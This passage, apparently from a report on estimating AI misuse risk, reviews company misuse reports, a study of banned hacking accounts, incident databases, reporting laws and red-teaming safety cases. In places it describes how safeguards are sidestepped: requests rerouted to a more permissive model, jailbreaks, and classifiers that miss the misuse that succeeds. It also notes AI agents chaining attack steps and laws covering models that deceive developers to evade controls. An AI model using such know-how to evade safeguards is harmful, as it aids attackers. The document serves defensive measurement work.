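| A catalogue of venom toxins and a method for optimising them | Software and research help | Largely let it through |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Research help and progress reports | Largely let it through |

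In the two toxin cases, the classifiers worked as intended. Anthropic built them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the researchers were experts working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. The smallpox-related application got through because it focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

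These cases show that testers' estimates of b are incomplete, because red-teaming measures how hard it is to get help that the developer blocks. Help that the developer has decided not to block requires no jailbreak, so b is 1. A developer could truthfully report that nobody had broken its biology safeguards while experts freely used the model for work that the developer considers worrying. Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot tell good from bad intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is to limit them to verified users.

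The first two cases also show that blocks are hard to interpret. The classifiers probably reduced g for the bird flu researcher, who spent weeks working with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of a stronger model. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the platform's developer responded to the blocks by sending sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic's records would then contain fewer dangerous requests, even if the researchers made just as many.

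Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is more useful for estimating frequency than a selection of striking cases, because it comes from a search over a fixed period. Multiplying it by 12 would not give a yearly total, since many of the same projects would appear every month. The search also could find only institutions that Anthropic could identify.

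### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft count

OpenAI also publishes case studies of operations that used its models. In August 2026 it banned Russian accounts that had promoted pro-Russian narratives with AI-written posts and a fake index of national "sovereignty" (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, came out on 8 October and covers one Russian and one Iranian operation.

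Russian operators whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI banned ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, where local staff apparently did not know who employed them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly saw the operators writing internal reports to a superior, and much less of the campaign content. A company may therefore learn a lot about an operation in which its model played a minor part. OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

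The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to place articles. OpenAI found nearly 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets, but the operation's social media comments got few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

Influence operations are the only area where these companies report something close to H, the harm per success. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation from 1 to 6 by how far its content spreads. OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the highest it has given to an operation it disrupted. Anthropic gave Category 2 to a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles but drew little response. The number of articles is a very poor guide to reach, and reach does not show whether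 the content changed anyone's mind.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on a wider set of evidence. Its May issue combines investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, with data from the Gemini models and the group's own research. According to CyberInsider, the September issue describes a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours. The latest issue, published on 16 November, again covers tools from other companies as well as Gemini.

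A model developer's monitoring can catch an operation before there is a victim, but it can't track the operation once the operator stops using the model. An incident-response investigation usually starts with a victim, so it can uncover an attack that used an open-weight model or a competitor's, but it misses attacks that victims never notice.

Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers AI alongside state hacking, cybercrime and resilience. The latest edition covers July 2025 to June 2026 and compares that period with the previous twelve months. Change is easier to measure across fixed periods than from a collection of cases, but a trend in all cyberattacks does not show how many of them involved AI.

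| Publisher | Main unit | Period or date | Main route to a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misuse report | Selected operations | December 2025 to August 2026 | Activity on Claude |
| OpenAI | Selected operations | October 2026 report | Activity on ChatGPT |
| Google | Operations and attackers' techniques | May, September and November 2026 issues | Victim investigations, tracking of known groups, activity on Gemini |
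| Microsoft | Threats and trends across cybersecurity | July 2025 to June 2026 | Microsoft's view of the wider threat landscape |

Adding the published cases together would not give a total number of operations or actors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) both describe a growing number of actors who appear to use several AI models, so two companies may each report part of the same operation. Separate operations may also share an actor. Anthropic linked its Central African case to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work, and OpenAI saw signs that its Latin American case was connected to the same organisation. The number of reports in a given month also depends on when companies choose to publish, so an increase in reports does not necessarily mean that misuse increased.

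### The study of 832 banned accounts

A larger sample can avoid some of the problems of hand-picked cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations.

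The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned that year. Guru and colleagues chose them because investigators had enough detail about their activity to match it to the catalogue. The sample therefore excludes accounts that Anthropic didn't notice, didn't ban or knew too little about.

Most of these accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malicious software, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

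#### How the risk score works

Each account gets a score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components: the threat the actor poses, what the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional cyber risk formulas instead multiply their components, as the decomposition of misuse risk does.

Suppose each component is worth up to 33 points, and an inexperienced user with no bad intent experiments with a coding tool and ends up with working attack software. The account might get 0 for the actor, 30 for the model's contribution and 30 for the possible impact, which gives 60 if the scores are added but 0 if they are multiplied. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that investigators would still notice such cases, and they state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

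That is a sensible choice for deciding which accounts to look at first, but it limits what outsiders can do with the results. An account that scores 60 does not have twice the expected harm of one that scores 30, and there is no known factor for converting a rise in the average score into a rise in A × b × g × H.

The score does reflect something that a count of techniques would miss. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 of the catalogue's techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because its AI agents linked many steps of an attack together, and the catalogue has no category for this.

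#### The rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Chance is very unlikely to explain an increase this large. If each half contained about 416 accounts, the 95% interval for the increase would be roughly 16 to 29 percentage points.

A change in which accounts entered the sample could explain it, though. Call accounts with a medium or higher score "riskier". In any sample,

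odds in the sample = odds among all misusers × (chance that a riskier account enters ÷ chance that a low-risk account enters)

The odds of a sampled account being riskier rose by a factor of 2.54, from 0.335/0.665, or 0.50, in the first half to 0.561/0.439, or 1.28, in the second. If the mix of actual users stayed the same and riskier accounts were as likely to enter the sample as before, the chance of a low-risk account entering it must have fallen to 1/2.54, or 39%, of its earlier value.

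Suppose the first half had 1,000 accounts, 335 of them riskier and 665 low-risk. The users don't change in the second half, but the sample includes only 262 of the low-risk accounts. The riskier share then rises from 33.5% to 56.1% (335 of 597).

Smaller changes would be enough if both groups' chances of entering the sample changed. The same rise would appear if low-risk accounts became 37% less likely to enter and riskier accounts became 59% more likely. These changes could have ordinary causes. Anthropic might have started blocking simple requests for malicious software earlier, leaving too little activity to analyse, or investigators might have spent more of their time on serious cases. If only low-risk accounts were affected, the second half of the sample should be about 40% smaller than the first, so comparing the number of accounts in each half would help to test that explanation.

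Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. They also point to a change in what the accounts did. Looking up user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while building attack tools became 12% less common. This change supports their view that more actors now use AI inside victims' networks, but the data come from the same sample. If the missing low-risk accounts belonged mostly to people building simple tools, their absence would produce the same pattern.

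Better models could also have raised the scores even if the people using them had not changed. The score includes what the model contributed, so someone who made the same request in January 2026 as in April 2025 might have received a more capable answer and therefore a higher score. That would be a real increase in risk, but it would be an increase in g rather than A.

The cut-off between low and medium can make the change look larger than it was. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of just under six points would raise the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%.

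The direction of the trend is probably right, because Google also describes attackers moving to autonomous agents, and its investigations often begin with victims rather than Claude accounts. The size of the change is much less certain. An outsider has little basis for concluding that dangerous users became 1.7 times as common, and even less for concluding that expected harm grew by that factor.

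### Why no published misuse involved Fable or Mythos

Anthropic says that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in its September report involved Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, its most capable models. There are several possible explanations for this. If the reason is strong safeguards, it is good news about b.

Both the bird flu researcher and Zhipu, the company in the distillation case, settled for less protected models, which is some direct evidence that the safeguards worked.

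Because of the June withdrawal, the public had also had Fable 5 for only about 65 days by the end of August, and it never had Mythos. Anthropic's report describes more than 30 cases other than distillation over nine months, or about one every nine days. At that rate, Anthropic would report about seven cases across all Claude models in 65 days.

| Share of misuse that Fable 5 would attract without stronger safeguards | Expected cases in 65 days | Chance of seeing none |
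|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 25% | 1.75 | 17% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3% |

These figures are based on the assumption that cases occur independently and at a steady rate. They imply that the absence of Fable 5 cases is unsurprising unless the model would have attracted a large share of all misuse. Investigations also take time, so misuse from August may not have appeared in a September report. However, Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and a confirmed attack with Fable 5 would have been very notable, so its absence is slightly more informative than the absence of a random case.

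Attackers may not have needed Fable, since the groups behind the espionage and extortion cases did serious damage with older models. Price is probably not the main reason they chose these models, at least for those who used stolen keys and paid nothing. But one Russian-speaking criminal did want a newer model, and tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, without success.

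Finally, Anthropic may have missed some cases. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so investigators can review more past activity than they can on services that retain nothing. But if the same classifiers both block and flag dangerous requests, a request they miss is answered and never flagged. Anthropic is then least likely to detect the misuse that succeeds. A skilled group may also save a good jailbreak for later.

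The safeguards most likely pushed some people to other models, and the period was probably too short to reveal much about the rest. Monthly counts of blocked requests on Fable would help distinguish between the explanations. Many blocked attempts and no known successes would point to working safeguards, while very few attempts would suggest that attackers were active elsewhere, though some misuse could have gone undetected in either case.

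### The delay between release and first reported misuse

Company reports can also help to estimate how soon after a release misuse begins. For any model with a reported case, the dates must fall in this order:

release ≤ first misuse ≤ first detection ≤ first report

An outsider usually knows when the model was released and either when the company noticed the misuse or when it published the report. The gap between those dates is an upper limit on the real delay before anyone misused the model, because it also includes the time the company took to notice and perhaps the time it took to publish. In contrast, only a minimum is known for the censored observations for safeguards.

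Few published cases name both a model and a date. The earliest usable case involves Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic released as a preview in February 2025. By June, Anthropic had identified a criminal using the tool to break into organisations.

| Model or product | Release | Earliest suitable case | Upper limit on the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | February 2025 | Criminal break-ins, identified in June 2025 | About 4 months |
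| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Bird flu research, discovered in May 2026 | About 12 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | The same research | About 7 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Zhipu's distillation attempt, by the end of August 2026 | Under 12 weeks |

Sonnet 4 may have been misused less than 12 months after its release. The researcher had worked with Claude for weeks when Anthropic discovered the activity, and someone else may have misused the model on its first day. The 12-month limit applies only to biology, and only if the research counts as misuse. Anthropic says only that its hacking cases involved "Haiku, Sonnet, and Opus models", so they may include earlier misuse of Sonnet 4 that outsiders cannot date. The Fable limit concerns an attempt to copy the model and does not show when the first successful attack took place.

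Companies can take months to detect misuse and publish a report on it. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign in mid-September and published its report about two months later, in November. In OpenAI's Iranian case, the first article under a fake byline appeared in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI's report, according to Antoniuk. If the operators used ChatGPT from the start, measuring to the publication date would overstate the time before misuse began by up to 15 months.

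For a model with no reported misuse, there is no upper limit. Averaging only the other models would not solve this problem, because the average would cover only misuse that a company had found and dated. Companies could make the limits much tighter by naming the model version in each case and giving the date of the first malicious request they can find in their records. These details would reveal little to attackers.

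## Incident records, crime and security data from outside the companies

News stories, court files and police reports may record misuse that an AI company never notices. They also cover harm done with open-weight models and with products whose makers publish nothing about misuse. These records are evidence about A, the number of serious attempts, and sometimes about H, the harm per success, but they seldom show whether the AI made any difference.

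### How the main incident databases work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of news articles, court filings and other sources about harm involving AI. Volunteers submit the sources, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

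That question is close to marginal risk, but editors have to answer it from published accounts, with no comparison group. Atherton and McGregor also tell them to leave out most demonstrations that harmed nobody and most cases in which a system's own safeguards stopped the harm. AIID therefore has almost no record of safeguards that worked, so it is a poor source for b.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and largely automated database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated news.

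MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's records by cause, type of risk and severity. It collects no incidents of its own, so it cannot independently confirm a trend in AIID. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two human reviewers rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If two experts disagree this much about the same reports, the severity ratings are weak evidence about H. MIT also plans to reclassify the whole archive with a different model, which could change past trends even if no new incidents are added.

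| Database | Who selects the entries | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Volunteers and editors | Incident numbers up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026 |
| OECD AIM | Language models reading a news feed | About 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |
| MIT tracker | AIID's editors | AIID's incidents, with added classifications |

### Why the counts rise

AIM gained about 2,700 entries in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which gives these totals, warns that more records do not mean an equal rise in actual incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three quantities:

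recorded incidents = use of AI × harm per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

The AIM count rose by about 70% from 2024 to 2025. If AI use grew by 50% and the chance of an incident being recorded grew by 14%, the count would rise by that much with no change in harm per use. The OECD also switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024. It has been reclassifying earlier records with the new method, but until it finishes, part of the rise could come from the switch.

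Mengesha and colleagues list six steps that must happen before a harm is included in an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to fit its definition. If half of the cases that reach each step pass it, 1.6% end up in the database. If 60% pass each step, 4.7% do, so the number of records triples even if the amount of harm stays the same.

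News coverage affects most of these steps. *Scheming in the wild*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that pursue hidden goals, notes that news-based databases favour cases that are novel, emotive or clearly harmful. These databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public attention inflates AIID's count now, but that incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. A future fall in the count could therefore be as misleading as the current rise.

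Incident counts for the most recent months are also always too low, because some reports arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a correction for this delay and uses Google search data to track changes in public attention. Such corrections help, but they need a good estimate of how much people use the system, and companies rarely publish one.

#### Editors' choices, duplicates and hazards

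AIID's incident counts can rise because its editors search in new places. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. For May to July 2026, Atherton reports 148, or 37% more. But at least 15 of those came from Kosovo, where Atherton had deliberately searched local coverage, working backwards in time. Without them, the increase is at most 23%. The search recovered cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but it makes the two periods hard to compare.

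Many of the entries also do not involve misuse. Atherton puts 64 of the 148 in groups that consist mainly of deliberate harm: 27 scams and impersonations, 25 influence operations and 12 cases of sexual imagery. Another 19 concern errors in formal records, such as court filings with invented citations, and 18 concern physical systems such as robotaxis. Anyone estimating misuse has to count the relevant groups separately.

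The same event can appear more than once in the OECD's *AIM*. The system adds articles to an event for four days and is then likely to treat further coverage as a new event. On 4 December 2026, AIM had two entries for what looks like the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Combining databases can create more duplicates. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed 9,705 news articles from three databases without removing incidents that appeared in more than one.

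Incident counts also depend on each database's definitions. In May 2026, hazards made up 37% of AIM's entries. AIM's hazards in early December included a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, about human extinction, and a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. Neither was an act of misuse. AIID would treat most general warnings as "issues" and leave them out of its incident count.

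A count of entries is almost useless for estimating H, because each entry counts as one incident regardless of how much was lost. In one AIM entry, a romance scammer used AI-generated pictures to try to deceive an 81-year-old man in Taiwan, but bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money. Another covers AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year.

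The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although their number has grown. This suggests that heavier coverage of AI explains part of the increase. The falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the amount of news about a product is a poor measure of how much people use it. Routine business news could double while the number of scams per user stayed the same.

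Aviation's experience suggests that a better database would not solve all of these problems. NASA has collected voluntary safety reports from pilots and others for decades. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA says these reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend. Incident databases are most useful for showing that a kind of harm has happened and how it happened. They also give a rough minimum for how often it has happened, once someone has removed the duplicates and hazards.

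### Software flaws and break-ins

Security researchers record software flaws whether or not anyone used AI to find them, so these records avoid some of the problems with news reports. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

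If AI became much better at finding flaws, that share would not necessarily rise, because an attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack, find a target that has not installed the fix and have a reason to attack it. Defenders use the same tools, and many of the flaws they find and report may never interest a criminal.

The constant share can sound more reassuring than it is, because the total has doubled:

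exploited flaws = recorded flaws × share exploited

| Period | Recorded flaws | Share exploited | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Under 50,000 | About 1.4% | Under 700 |
| 2026, to mid-November | Over 100,000 | About 1.4% | Over 1,400 |

If attackers had exploited only as many flaws as in 2025, the share would have fallen to about 0.7%. The share stayed the same, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled. The rise may turn out to be larger, because attackers have had less time to exploit the flaws recorded in 2026 and investigators have had less time to notice the attacks.

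This doubling does not measure AI misuse. VulnCheck attributes the surge in recorded flaws to AI, but that does not show how attackers exploited them. The number of exploited flaws also does not show how many victims there were, because criminals may use one flaw against thousands of companies and another against a single target.

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers a later stage, the break-ins themselves, and classifies them by how the attacker got in. A rise in the share that begin with an exploited flaw would suggest that the extra flaws are causing harm. The 2026 edition came out in May, too early to cover most of this year's surge, so the 2027 edition will be a better test. Even that edition would be evidence about harm from all hacking, and someone would still have to estimate AI's contribution.

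### What a chatbot added to three attacks

Police and court records can be more informative about single cases than databases are, because investigators can search a suspect's devices and demand records from companies. Such records can show that an attacker used a chatbot, but it is much harder to establish what the attacker would have done without it.

On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a rented truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. The city's police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him information already available on the internet and warned him against illegal activity. It may have saved him time, but a trained soldier with a search engine could probably have found the same information. The police evidence shows that he used the model but is compatible with a g close to zero.

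In May 2025, a bomber damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. A federal complaint against an alleged accomplice cites records from an AI chat application showing that the bomber had looked for information about explosives. It also accuses the accomplice of sending him large amounts of a chemical ingredient. The chatbot may have answered his questions, but the answers would have been of little use without the materials.

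That same month, an attacker injured three pupils with a knife at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. Atherton lists it among several cases of violence in which the attacker reportedly consulted ChatGPT. A stabbing requires little technical knowledge, so P0 was already high and the model could raise it only slightly. Conversations with a chatbot could still make an attacker more determined, but that would increase A rather than g, and no capability test or uplift trial would detect it.

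In another case on Atherton's list, someone reportedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of bodies and concealing evidence, both before and after the killing of doctoral students at the University of South Florida. Advice on concealment could make an arrest less likely, which would matter for H if the killer killed again, but it does not make the killing itself more likely to succeed.

These cases show only that some people planning violence consult chatbots, which is unsurprising given how widely chatbots are used. The cases involve attackers whom police identified, so they may underrepresent careful ones. Anyone forecasting the first AI-enabled terrorist attack has to decide whether an attack counts if the attacker only used a chatbot to look something up.

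### Why AI use is hard to detect

The victim of a phishing email sees only the email, which a chatbot or a competent human could have written. The same is true of much malicious software. A cloned voice is more distinctive, but a frightened parent on the phone may not notice that it is fake. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company.

Investigators usually need one of a few kinds of trace:

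- chat histories on a seized phone or computer
- account records from the company that hosts the model
- instructions to a model left inside malicious software
- visible errors in a fake image or video
- a confession

Most of these become available only after police have a suspect or a security firm has a copy of the attacker's tools. Ordinary fraud cases often have neither, so AI's role in them is probably the most undercounted.

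It is risky to guess from content alone which company's model someone used. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors not to infer this from writing style and to beware of unreliable detectors. Genuine content can also be mistaken for AI output. In one incident in Atherton's roundup, Grok reportedly labelled a genuine video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu as a deepfake.

These errors can badly distort crime statistics. Suppose that police receive 1,000 fraud reports and criminals used AI in 400 of them. If victims recognise it in 10% of those cases, and wrongly suspect it in 5% of the other 600, then 70 reports mention AI. The statistics would put AI's share at 7% instead of 40%, and 30 of the 70 mentions would be mistaken. If victims then began to recognise AI in 20% of the cases where it was used, mentions would rise by 57%, to 110, even though criminals had not changed their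 behaviour.

Investigators do better with a specific campaign. The World Internet Conference reports that the FBI has warned of criminals using AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials since April 2025. Court cases are most informative when AI is part of the offence. The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish certain sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, so prosecutors have to address how the defendant made the images. In a fraud trial, they only have to prove the deception and may never mention the software. Criminal cases are therefore likely to give a fuller picture of AI-generated sexual images than of AI-assisted fraud.

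### Legal duties to report serious incidents

New laws require some developers to report incidents to governments. These reports could fill some gaps in the public record, but the laws cover few kinds of misuse and require little to be published.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of the largest models. They have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

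- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

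None of the three attacks above would clearly qualify, because the attackers used working products as ordinary customers and each attack was far too small to count as a catastrophe. The same is true of nearly all fraud and sexual imagery.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Its definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Developers of those models can follow a voluntary code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

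| Rules | Who reports | To whom | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | California's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and organisations that use the systems | National authorities | No duty to publish the reports |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model developers | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No duty to publish the reports |

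A killing planned with a chatbot could count under the European rules if the developer's model contributed to it, even indirectly. But the developer would first have to learn of the connection, perhaps from police or the press. If the model was open-weight and ran on a private computer, the developer might never find out. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition still excludes many harms that most people would call serious, and that no one is required to combine reports sent to different authorities.

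New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties for a few developers from 2027, but it also doesn't require public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

Outsiders may not be able to use California's summary to assess a particular model, because the state removes identifying details and combines the cases. A summary with no incidents would also be weak evidence of safety, because the threshold is so high. Governments could publish more useful data for estimating misuse, such as the number of reports by type of harm, the month of each incident and whether the model's weights were open. Those details would reveal little about victims or methods, and would let outsiders compare the official reports with the news-based databases.

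## Forecasts and risk models that combine the evidence

Published findings about A, b, g and H usually concern different AI models, actors and harms, so an outsider can't just multiply them. Some researchers build a formal risk model and ask experts to estimate the values nobody has measured. Others ask experts or skilled forecasters to estimate the final risk directly.

### From safeguard tests to a decision

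Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote their example safety case to connect red-teaming results to a release decision. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that this connection requires a threshold that determines which action follows from a given test result.

First, specialists in the threat write harmful requests that cover what an attacker would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model would be). This produces a curve for each red team member, showing requests answered against hours spent.

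Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves the accounts open and tells testers each time it would have banned them. It then adds the time needed to replace each account to the tester's hours. A second team measures how long a replacement takes. Suppose a tester gets ten answers in 40 hours and would have been banned twice. If replacing an account takes 15 hours, those ten answers count as 70 hours of work.

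The developer then puts the combined curve into the uplift model, which represents safeguards as time lost by attackers. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 90 requests and can make three a day. This takes 30 days with an unprotected model, or 90 if evading the safeguards adds 60 days. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth would persist for 90, the safeguards stop four out of five of the attackers who would otherwise have got all the answers. The same 60-day delay would stop almost nobody if most attackers would persist for a year. A figure for red-team hours is therefore of little use without an estimate of how long attackers would persist, which Clymer and colleagues get by surveying experts.

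Finally, the developer chooses a maximum level of expected harm, T, and follows three rules:

- It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T.
- It keeps testing after release, and lets the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could.
- If the estimate is heading above T, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

The month is an arbitrary choice, but Clymer and colleagues check it against their simulation, in which risk passes T three months after a universal jailbreak appears. The developer would have about two months to notice the jailbreak and one to respond. That margin exists only because the simulated attacks take months, and it also depends on the assumption that news of a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and Clymer and colleagues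 leave such threats to future work.

The safety case has a clear structure, but much of it rests on judgement. It lists only "expert assessment" as evidence that the uplift model's assumptions and inputs are cautious. It also requires testers who are more competent on average than the attackers, which is reasonable when the attackers are novices but not when they work for a state agency. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and they warn that a developer who makes every input cautious may be "crying wolf".

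### Splitting an attack into steps

The uplift model represents a whole attack with one curve that plots success against time. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, instead splits attacks into steps and asks experts how an AI model would change each one.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses expert judgment to turn benchmark results into risk estimates for a single step, in which a criminal group creates malicious software and installs it at a large company. Forecasters had previously put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. In a two-hour workshop, cybersecurity experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks. For each task, the experts estimated the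 group's chance of success if it used an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

The experts estimated 30 to 35% for the models of the time and 40 to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after a discussion. Some participants felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had nudged their estimates up.

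The experts worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same information. One group thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that writing real malicious software involves many connected problems, so puzzle scores are weak evidence of how much a model would help. Testing models on more puzzles would not settle this disagreement, so the researchers recommend trials with human users, which measure that help more directly.

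#### The ransomware model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine complete attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The first two factors together correspond to A.

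In one of the nine, skilled criminal groups break into small companies, steal their data and encrypt their systems for ransom. Without AI, the best estimates for the uncertain steps are:

| Step | Chance of success, given success so far |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Exploring the network | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
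| Collecting data | 90% |
| Keeping a link to the attackers | 90% |
| Copying data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% |

Each of the nine steps succeeds at least half the time, but the chance of completing them all is 6.4%. If ten groups each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, the expected damage is about $102 million a year. Murray and colleagues compared this baseline with crime data. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these groups, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. The research firm Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million.

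*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how experts estimate the effect of AI using scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. The experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and estimate again. The researchers combine the second set of estimates. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them.

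| Quantity | Best estimate without AI | With the best AI of late 2025, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65 million | $0.28 million to $1.8 million |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |

The top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value with AI is $103 million, almost the same as the baseline. AI could still add to the damage, because the baseline multiplies single best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is higher. For an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

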